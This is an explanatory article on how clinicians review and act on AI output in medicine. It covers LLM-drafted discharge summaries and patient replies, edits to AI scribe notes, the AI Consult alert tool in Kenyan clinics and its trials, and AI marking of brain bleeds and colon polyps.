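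This experiment doesn't give a catch rate, because the senior doctors did not rate the accounts before editing. The AI drafts may have started with more errors, and the residents may have caught the same share in both sets of accounts. The residents had never treated these patients. The models were already old when the study appeared, and could take in so little text at once that the tool had to summarise summaries, which often scrambled the order of events. Small and colleagues, one of whom works for the company that makes the tool, write that newer models no longer need this workaround.

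Physicians' own summaries also contain errors. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared the two kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays and found similar overall quality, with more errors in the LLM's versions but little potential for harm. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, the LLM's extra errors were mainly omissions and inaccuracies, while physicians were just as likely to include statements that the record did not support. Some of the physicians' unsupported statements may have been facts they knew but had not yet written down. If the two rates of fabrication really are equal, the LLM's drafts match physicians' summaries on fabrications even if review catches none, but reviewers still have to catch omissions, which are harder to see.

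A pilot with a newer model ran at Stanford Health Care from 1 August to 11 October 2025. Every morning, eleven physicians received draft discharge summaries by email from MedAgentBrief, a tool that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the drafts for 57% of 384 discharges. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that, in feedback on 100 drafts, the physicians noted omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in 2. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm.

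One draft was rated as likely to cause moderate harm. It correctly recorded a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but it left out that the patient had already finished the treatment course and that the oral drug was meant to prevent an unrelated problem. The next doctor could have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Two independent reviewers decided that the draft posed no risk, so reviewers can disagree about how serious an error is even when they all see it.

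TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the study's description of the omissions as identifiable during physician review. This is nearly circular, because the researchers learned of the omissions from physicians' reports. The 25% leaves out anything the physicians overlooked. The drafts also sometimes corrected the physicians. April Liang, a hospital doctor and co-author, recalled a draft that drew attention to a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the hospital stay but was something the family doctor needed to know about.

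In England, Chelsea and Westminster Hospital has used an LLM to help write discharge summaries since August 2025, and the NHS plans to offer the tool nationally. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) reports that the Royal College of General Practitioners wants an independent safety evaluation first, including tests in high-pressure settings. The British Medical Association had been assured that a person would sign off every summary, but was still concerned about the speed of the rollout. The NYU results support testing under pressure, because a reviewer with half an hour may catch errors that one with three minutes misses.

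### Replies to patients

Patients in the United States send their doctors many messages through online portals, and several hospitals use LLMs to draft the replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, most of which tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Clinicians ignored most of the drafts. Three pilots in working clinics reported use rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20%. The 17.5% rate rose to 35.8% at a later follow-up, and clinicians in that pilot used only 2.6% of the drafts with few or no edits.

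Low use limits the harm that bad drafts can do. In a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Deciding whether to use a draft is part of the review, and clinicians seem to do it fairly well. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used a second LLM to count errors and found 0.69 per draft overall, but 0.27 in the drafts that clinicians had used.

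The errors in used drafts were more often subtle failures of clinical reasoning than those in unused drafts, such as not passing on an urgent problem, not telling the patient when to seek help, or considering too few possible diagnoses. Clinicians apparently reject obviously poor drafts but more often accept drafts with these subtler errors. But a model counted the errors, and it may have missed some or reported others that weren't there. Clinicians may also have used drafts mainly for simple questions, where there is less to get wrong, and they could still correct a draft after choosing it.

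How clinicians edit also affects the result. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: from scratch, by editing an LLM's draft directly, or by telling the LLM what to change. Telling the LLM what to change took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced new errors, which the formula above doesn't count. The LLM's answers were mostly accurate, and much of the editing adapted general advice to the hospital's own practice, but the team still saw signs of automation bias.

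Reviewing drafts can take up much of the time they save. In one trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply in an NYU study, but that reviewing and editing them may offset this saving. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports that a 2026 analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, led by researchers at Dartmouth College, concluded that drafts could add editing work in some cases.

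### What clinicians change in scribe notes

Record systems can store both the scribe's draft and the signed note, so researchers can see every change between them. In the Davis pilot in July and August 2024, Taylor had such data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and signed 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Signing a draft unchanged isn't necessarily careless, because the physicians found no problem in about two-thirds of the drafts they rated. Researchers can't use the log alone to distinguish a correct note that needed no changes from a wrong one that nobody read.

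*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that 1.9% of clinicians accepted drafts with almost no change, while another 13.5% seem to have restructured them wholesale. Medical specialty did not explain the difference. A hospital that knows only its average amount of editing would not notice the clinicians who change almost nothing.

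Reviewers may also add text far more readily than they delete it. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted 2,274. The median note gained 50 words and lost none. This fits the finding that omissions are the most common error, but the same pattern would appear if doctors added what they remembered and skimmed the rest of the draft.

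Many edits have little to do with errors. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians in California in January and February 2026 about using the AI scribe Abridge. The clinicians corrected some serious mistakes. One draft had recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's, and others included a conversation about another patient's chemotherapy from when a nurse came into the room. But the clinicians also edited notes to satisfy insurers, protect themselves legally, shorten the text and make it sound professional.

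Doctors repeatedly put doubt back into drafts that stated as fact a diagnosis they had mentioned only as a possibility. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) similarly found that, in edited passages, clinicians added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. False certainty can mislead the next doctor even when the draft contains no invented facts. Clinicians catch some of these errors, but how many they miss can't be determined from interviews or logs.

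In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a 2025 survey of British general practitioners, 44% of scribe users said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. Users differed in how many notes they corrected, with 41% saying they corrected nearly all and 16% saying a tenth or fewer. Some of that 16% may have had better drafts or patients with simpler problems, and others may have read their drafts less carefully.

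Edit logs are more useful for detecting change than for measuring safety. Taylor recommends tracking the share of notes that clinicians edit heavily and the share they leave unedited. If the unedited share rises sharply while audits find as many errors as before, clinicians are probably checking less.

### Why careful reading is hard

A draft doesn't show what it has left out, so finding an omission depends on how well the doctor remembers the visit. In the Davis pilot, physicians made a quarter of their ratings more than 21 hours after the visit. By then a busy doctor may have seen twenty other patients. The sources for a discharge summary, however, are still in the record, so a doctor who reads them can find what the draft omitted.

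Fluent text makes errors even harder to catch. Readers often take bad grammar or a confused order as signs of carelessness, but an LLM's draft seldom has either, even when it gives the wrong dose. Guo and colleagues' interviewees also complained that the drafts were wordy, and doctors can more easily overlook a wrong detail when they have more text to read.

Reading drafts also takes time, and drafting does not save much of it. The emergency department study estimated that reading its 248 drafts once would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds per note, not counting any comparison with memory or the record. In the randomised trial of two scribes, the better one saved about half a minute on a five-minute note. A doctor who has been signing drafts after a glance could lose the whole saving by starting to read them properly. *For the record* cites a simulation in which editing a draft took 4.5 minutes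 on average. In *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, a trial of AI notes in primary care, review took 15.2% of the length of the consultation, or about a minute and a half for a ten-minute visit.

Better drafts don't necessarily save clinicians the time it takes to check them. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on whether patients were keeping to their treatment. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content, yet they reported no significant time savings. Because they were responsible for every statement, they had to check them all to find the few that were wrong.

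Doctors may also misjudge how much time they save. In the Stanford pilot, they believed the drafts saved more than ten minutes per summary, but according to computer logs the drafts saved three minutes at most. Their burnout scores still fell, from 1.75 to 1.20 on a 0-to-4 scale, though the pilot had no control group. If correcting drafts is less tiring, doctors benefit, but they may also give a task that feels easy less attention than it needs.

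### Aids to checking

Software can help by reducing the number of errors in the draft, which lowers p in the formula, or by making the remaining errors easier to find, which raises c.

Links from each statement to its source should raise c, because a doctor who doubts a dose can open the note it came from instead of searching the record. The drafts in the NYU study had no such links, though the tool's makers have since added them. The Stanford drafts had them from the start, so neither study compared doctors with and without links. Links cannot reveal an omission, since a missing sentence has no link. They can also give false reassurance. When a scribe records a thumb splint that the doctor proposed and then rejected, as Fox and colleagues found, the link would lead to a passage in which the doctor mentions a splint.

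Software could also mark the passages it rates as least reliable. If the marks are accurate, they would direct clinicians' limited attention to where it is most useful. However, LLMs can be wrong in passages that show no sign of doubt, and readers may check unmarked text less carefully than before. *AgenticSum* (2026) describes a system that rewrites weakly supported passages before the clinician sees the draft. This could lower the error rate in drafts (p), but its effect on the share of errors that clinicians catch (c) is harder to predict, because the remaining errors would already have survived one check.

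A second model can also check the first model's draft. The LLM that counted errors in patient replies was built for this purpose, and it works better when it can consult earlier messages and local practice than when it is given only the draft. It counted fewer errors in drafts that clinicians had used, which suggests that its judgement broadly agrees with theirs, but this doesn't show whether clinicians who receive its warnings send fewer faulty replies. The checker's instructions also matter, as they did in Fox and colleagues' audit. A checker that confirms nearly every suspected error would give doctors too many warnings, and one that rejects any doubtful case would miss many real errors.

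### A false diabetes diagnosis

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that the man requested his full medical records and traced the diagnosis to a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that helps general practices process incoming documents. He had recently gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary didn't mention this. It described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, listed drugs and doses, and gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

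Matthew Noble, a doctor responding for the health service, told Nolan that a medical summariser, a staff member who processes documents for the record, had noticed the mistake and begun to correct it. The summariser then got distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a one-off human error and said that a person reviews every document before filing. Another health service employee replied that such slips are fairly inevitable when a tool produces completely inaccurate summaries.

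By Noble's account, the reviewer caught the error but accidentally saved the uncorrected draft. A system that allows this will lose some corrections. The false entry presumably led to the invitation, since the screening service had no reason to doubt the diagnosis. The error came to light the next day, when the man went for a routine blood test and a nurse questioned the diagnosis and looked through his history with him.

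## Tools that read the record and warn of a possible mistake

A checking tool looks for errors in the clinician's own note, diagnosis and choice of drugs, whereas a drafting tool leaves the clinician to find the software's errors. AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its clinics in and around Nairobi, is worth examining closely because researchers have tested it on real patients in two large studies and Penda has published its prompts.

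Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, spend a fourth as supervised interns and then see patients of all ages on their own. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The two studies tested whether such warnings improve care over thousands of visits.

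### From a typed note to a coloured alert

AI Consult checks five parts of a visit: the vital signs and main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests ordered, the diagnosis, and the treatment. When the clinician finishes typing in one of these fields and moves to another, the record system sends what has been entered so far, without the patient's name, to an LLM (OpenAI's GPT-4o in both studies). Korom and colleagues report that responses took under three seconds on average, and that the tool produced 155,450 of them over 20,589 visits, or between seven and eight per visit.

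An earlier version of Penda's tool ran only when the clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda also considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable taking it back.

Every check is a new conversation with the LLM, and each part of the visit has its own instructions. These describe the clinic and its staff, summarise local guidelines, define three levels of severity (green, yellow and red) and give worked examples of each. In one example, a four-year-old has a cough and difficulty breathing, but the clinician has not recorded the child's breathing rate. The correct answer is red, with advice to count the breaths and look for signs of respiratory distress.

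Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave the plan unchanged. In one real case, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a toddler with diarrhoea, then removed it after a red alert showed that the stool test had found no parasites. When a clinician changes an entry, the check runs again and may return a milder colour.

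### Setting thresholds in words

Penda's staff adjusted AI Consult's alert threshold by rewriting the definitions and examples in its prompt, because the tool has no numerical threshold to raise or lower. They wanted missing vital signs to trigger a red alert, because a clinician can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. But early versions also showed red for many gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required clinicians to write far more than they normally did, so Penda made the rule more lenient. The published instructions tell the LLM not to use red for a missing sexual history when the patient has a mild sore throat.

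Some unhelpful alerts did not fit local practice. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the example of warnings about missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda does not routinely take. Others came from software faults. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could start a new check on a half-written note, which produced another red alert, and so on. The tool shows the green tick because, without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming.

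Thresholds written in words can also contradict each other. The instructions for vital signs classify a breathing complaint with no recorded breathing rate or oxygen level as yellow, but a few lines later they classify the same omission as red. An LLM that receives both rules may give similar patients different colours, and nobody would notice from the alert alone.

All this work was meant to prevent alert fatigue. Hospitals had already had this problem with older automated sepsis warnings, some of which flagged many patients without sepsis and missed many who had it. Penda's clinicians still complained about some alerts after the adjustments. One wrote that the tool showed red for injected drugs even when the notes included the reason, which was that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down.

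### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Penda and OpenAI studied the tool from 30 January to 18 April 2025. It used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, according to OpenAI. In each of 15 clinics, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians could see the tool's alerts. It ran silently for the other half, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received. The first month was an induction period, and the main results come from the seven weeks after it.

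The study reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's announcement lists 20,859 visits with the tool, while the paper's tables list 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits. The error is too small to affect the results.

To measure errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 1 or 2 as an error. For example, prescribing an antibiotic with no recorded reason could score a 1.

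| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report that clinicians had to use the tool in about 14 visits to avoid one treatment error and about 18 to avoid one diagnostic error. Together, these figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. A reduction of this size matters in a chain with 400,000 visits a year, but by the raters' standard, about half the visits with the tool still had a treatment error.

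That standard was hard to apply consistently. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters didn't know which group a visit came from, so random disagreement would not by itself favour the group with the tool, but it makes the absolute error rates uncertain.

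The raters saw only the record, which is a more serious problem. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who had always examined the chest but began recording it only after a few weeks of alerts would appear to have improved. This may explain why errors in history and examination fell the most. It is less likely to explain the fall in inappropriate medication, from 59% of visits to 52%, because the prescription is in the record either way. However, a fuller note can also make a prescription look better justified.

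The tool did not reduce every kind of mistake. Raters found that 27% of visits in each group lacked a relevant additional diagnosis. Korom and colleagues and OpenAI both describe a child whose blood test showed anaemia, which the clinician had left out of the diagnosis until an alert flagged it. The tool evidently catches some of these omissions, but either it catches too few to change the overall rate or clinicians seldom act on its warnings.

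Korom and colleagues also compared the raters' judgements with the last colour the tool gave, or would have given, in each part of the visit. The percentages show how often the raters found an error.

| Part of the visit | Last colour red | Last colour yellow | Last colour green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
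| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

A red alert was a fairly good sign of an error in diagnosis or treatment. For tests, the raters found about as many errors after green as after red, so the colour did not help clinicians spot them. A third of the treatment plans given a green tick also contained an error, and automation bias could lead a clinician to take the tick as approval and stop looking for mistakes.

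The share of visits in which any part began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Clinicians with the tool may have learned to avoid the mistakes, or learned what to include in a note to avoid a red alert.

### Follow-up calls, safety reports and interests

Penda telephones patients eight days after a visit, and fewer than 40% answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' later behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who had received inappropriate drugs went elsewhere for care less often (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the drugs.

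Staff filed 12 safety reports, seven in the group with the tool, AI Consult, and five in the other group. Each group had one death. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing a clinician. AI Consult was running in the background and had produced several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the induction period. AI Consult had produced red alerts recommending oxygen, but the software did not yet display them reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

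Korom and colleagues judged that the tool might have prevented harm in six of the 12 cases and caused none. It failed to warn in three cases, including one in which a clinician prescribed an unsafe drug in early pregnancy. Twelve reports are too few to compare the groups, and staff can only report harm that they notice.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Seven of the study's 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten worked at Penda. The random assignment, blinded ratings and published analysis code offer some protection against bias. Still, finding out whether patients benefited required a trial that neither company controlled.

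### A trial that measured treatment failure

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial that ran in 16 Penda clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which now used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Patients belonged to the group of the officer who treated them. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and the analysis included 9,347 of them.

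Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or hospital care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which group each patient was in, decided which events counted as treatment failure.

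Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and in 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish a benefit. The tool group had 14 hospitalisations or deaths, and the other group had 17. Reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out a rare harm.

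The panel also rated the notes of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it. Using the tool cost about 4 US cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, according to an analysis that the researchers added after the trial.

The Gates Foundation paid for this trial, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no part in designing or analysing the trial. Two authors, Korom and Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda. Michigan Public reports that Bilal Mateen, a senior author and PATH's chief AI officer, is working to introduce the tool worldwide.

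### More failures but lower odds

The trial's two main results seem to conflict. Treatment failed in a slightly larger share of patients in the tool group (a crude odds ratio of about 1.08), yet the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours the tool. Both can be correct if the groups had different mixes of clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
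|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

In each clinic, the tool cuts failures by a quarter. But most patients in the tool group attended clinic A, where treatment fails more often with or without the tool, so the tool looks harmful in the totals. An adjusted analysis removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic.

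The real groups were similarly uneven. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. Assigning officers at random does not guarantee balanced patient groups, because some officers see many more patients than others and they work in different places. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the imbalance would explain the reversal. Differences between individual officers could also contribute, and the trial's statistical model adjusted for both.

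The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but its confidence interval is wide, running from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that this means five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Their model's estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it may seem, because such a model pulls each small clinic's estimate towards the average of all the clinics.

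Michigan Public's article reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and says it was not statistically significant because failures were rare. The 23% is 1 minus the adjusted odds ratio. A reader would naturally conclude that fewer patients failed treatment with the tool, but the trial recorded eight more failures with it. The article's explanation also suggests that the decrease was real and the trial was merely too small to confirm it. The trial was too small to detect a modest effect, but its results are also compatible with no benefit.

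### Good advice that clinicians did not fully follow

The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 and mostly so in 424, or about 92% altogether. It rated the advice neutral in 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31, and plainly unsafe and inappropriate in 11.

Penda has about 1,000 visits a day. If a third of them produced one red alert each, an unsafe rate of 4.2% would mean that clinicians received about 14 pieces of unsafe or inappropriate advice a day. Penda's small audit in 2024 had found none, but it covered an earlier version, and the panel looked only at red alerts.

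Safe advice may also not be useful, since an alert that recommends a harmless extra question could earn the top rating and still waste the clinician's time. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time and rarely wrong. The panel's 92% is therefore not the positive predictive value of red alerts, which is the share that identify a real mistake.

Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 of the 1,000 cases (19.5%), partly followed it in 573 (57.3%) and did not follow it in 232 (23.2%). The panel then judged whether each decision to follow or not to follow the alert was clinically justified, and found 716 decisions unjustified. That figure is not a count of mistreated patients. The trial's diagram of the 1,000 cases makes it possible to separate the judgements.

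| What the clinician did | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Fully followed the advice | 180 | 15 |
| Partly followed it | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 |

In more than two-thirds of the unjustified decisions, the clinician had followed some of the advice. These could include stopping an unnecessary antibiotic but skipping a recommended test. The panel mostly thought clinicians should have done more of what a sound alert recommended. The 72% figure does not measure patient harm or cover visits without a red alert.

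The panel may also have judged too harshly, because it worked from records and a clinician may know things that are not in them, such as that the patient cannot afford a test or that the pharmacy has run out of a drug. Even so, in most of the 701 cases where clinicians did not fully follow the advice and the panel disagreed with them, the clinicians probably had no unrecorded good reason, so many correct warnings had little or no effect.

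The 2025 study gives some idea of why. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first weeks it was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had hardly changed what they did. Some clinicians had not understood that red alerts were important. Others wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late.

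Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% during the induction period, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 13% afterwards. The software also improved during the induction period, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. Some clinicians did not respond to the coaching. Among those who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate rose again towards the end.

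Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts rewards them for clearing a red alert whether or not the advice is right, and in some cases they might do so by rewording the note. A better target would count only alerts that an independent reviewer had found correct, but this would take far more work.

Clinicians need to reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), another paper with Agweyu as first author, examined an LLM tool in African primary care. In 118 encounters, or 8% of the total, a risk in the clinician's first notes was fully resolved by the end. The paper also warns of an imbalance between how often clinicians adopted harmful and beneficial outputs. An alert system can therefore do less good than its high share of good advice suggests.

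### Why better-rated care did not measurably improve health

The trial was designed to detect only a large effect on a rare outcome. Its designers expected treatment to fail in 2% of patients without the tool and planned to enrol enough patients to detect a fall to 1%. Few interventions in primary care halve the failure rate. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events such as hospitalisation and death, and Mateen told Michigan Public that the number was about 139,000.

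Many of the patients would also have recovered whatever the clinician did. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with conditions that get better without treatment. About 60% of the trial's patients had a feverish or infectious illness, and the trial excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral. A patient wrongly given an antibiotic for a cold, for example, will usually be well within two weeks despite the error.

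A rough calculation from both studies' figures suggests that the expected effect was small. If treatment errors occur in 57% of visits without the tool and cause all treatment failures, which affect 2% of patients, then about 3.5% of errors lead to a failure. The tool prevented about 7 treatment errors per 100 visits, so it would prevent about 2.5 failures per 1,000 visits, well within the trial's range of 13 fewer to one more. The effect could be larger if the tool mainly prevents the most dangerous errors, and smaller if many failures are unrelated to errors.

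If officers followed only some of the alerts, the effect would be smaller still. The trial added no incentives for following them, whereas the 2025 results came from weeks of active coaching. The two groups may also have been more alike than the researchers intended. The earlier study ended four days before the trial began, so some officers in the group without the tool may have used it for weeks and learned from it. Colleagues in the same clinic could share what they had learned, and a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the group without the tool access to the alerts.

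Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later. A baby whose heart defect went unnoticed might seem well at both follow-up calls, so the missed diagnosis would not have counted as a failure in the trial.

Care may also have improved less than the ratings suggest. Officers could copy parts of the LLM's suggestions into their notes, so a better-written plan may partly reflect the LLM's writing. More concrete measures of what officers did showed no clear improvement. Among patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with the tool and 5.5% without it, and fewer than a quarter of those diagnosed started treatment in either group. Some of these comparisons involve too few patients to rule out a benefit, but the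 results are a reason to treat the ratings of notes with caution.

A newer LLM might give better advice. GPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's most capable model for health questions when the 2025 study appeared, and Penda had chosen it partly because slower models would have responded too late. But a better LLM alone would not make clinicians act on warnings, and most of the red alerts they did not fully follow were already sound.

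Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, evaluated LLM support for health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria using on-site physicians and laboratory tests. A physician in the clinic can examine the patient, and a laboratory test can show whether an infection was present. Unlike a panel's review of notes, these checks don't depend on how well the health worker or the LLM wrote the note.

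## Tools that mark possible findings on medical images

Tools that mark medical images have had larger trials than AI Consult. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, followed almost 106,000 women for two years. That is about eleven times as many patients as the Nairobi trial had.

### From an image to a mark

A detector learns from images in which experts have outlined the abnormalities or biopsies have confirmed them. Training adjusts its settings so that it gives high scores to regions with an abnormality and low scores to regions without one. It then scores each region of a new image and draws a box around any region whose score exceeds a threshold. To sort whole examinations, it also needs a single score for each, such as the highest score of any region. A high score means that a region resembles the abnormalities in the training images, but the score is not necessarily the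 probability of disease.

As with other flagging tools, a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false marks. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) gives results for three tools that hospitals in Moscow routinely used to detect bleeding in the brain on CT scans.

| Tool | Bleeds missed | False alarms on scans without a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | 15 of 580 (2.6%) | 153 of 622 (24.6%) |
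| AI-2 | 11 of 238 (4.6%) | 80 of 906 (8.8%) |
| AI-3 | 19 of 283 (6.7%) | 60 of 788 (7.6%) |

These are three products tested on different scans, so the threshold may not explain all of the contrast.

Radiologists have thresholds too, though nobody sets them explicitly. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (2026) tested a tool on 495 head scans. The tool missed 4.1% of bleeds and raised false alarms on 15.4% of the scans without one. The routine reports on the same scans missed 8.1% and gave false alarms on 3.7%. The tool had a lower threshold for reporting a bleed, which is reasonable if a radiologist checks every alarm but a poor choice if nobody does.

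Software needs a much stricter threshold for marking video than for marking a single picture. At 25 frames per second, an eight-minute inspection of the bowel contains 12,000 frames. If the software wrongly marked one frame in a thousand, a dozen false boxes would appear in each examination. Its maker can suppress many of these by showing a box only when the suspicious area persists over several frames, but the software may then miss a polyp that is visible only briefly.

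### Marks during reading, marks after reading, and sorting

The timing of the marks also matters. In concurrent reading, the marks are visible throughout. This adds little time and is the only practical choice during a live procedure, but the clinician never forms an opinion without the tool, and a wrong mark can mislead them.

In second reading, the software shows its marks only after the clinician has examined the image unaided. This preserves the clinician's own search but takes longer. Software can also re-read scans days after a radiologist has reported them.

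Sorting software acts before anyone opens the images. It may move an urgent scan up the queue or determine how many radiologists should read each scan. Sorting alone doesn't show radiologists where to look, so it can't directly help them see a finding they would otherwise miss. Some products both sort scans and mark possible findings, which makes it hard to tell whether the sorting or the marks produced a result.

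### Live marking of polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and inspects its lining, mostly while drawing the camera back out. Polyp-detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether the marked area is a polyp and whether to remove it, and a laboratory later examines any tissue removed.

The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, compared 400 patients at four Danish centres whose doctors used the GI Genius tool with 395 whose doctors did not. The rate was 59.1% with the tool and 46.6% without it. Among screening patients, it was 74.4% with the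 tool and 58.1% without it.

The extra findings did not come with more unnecessary surgery. The rate at which doctors removed tissue that turned out to be harmless was 15.1% with the tool and 17.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this rate measures the doctors' decisions. A false box that the doctor recognises and ignores takes some attention but doesn't affect the rate, so we can't tell from the trial's results how often the software was wrong.

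The trial was quasi-randomised, meaning that patients were not assigned fully at random, which leaves more room for differences between the groups. The improvement was also statistically significant only among doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies. Beginners, who might be expected to benefit most, may also have improved, since their group was smaller and a real effect is harder to detect in a smaller group.

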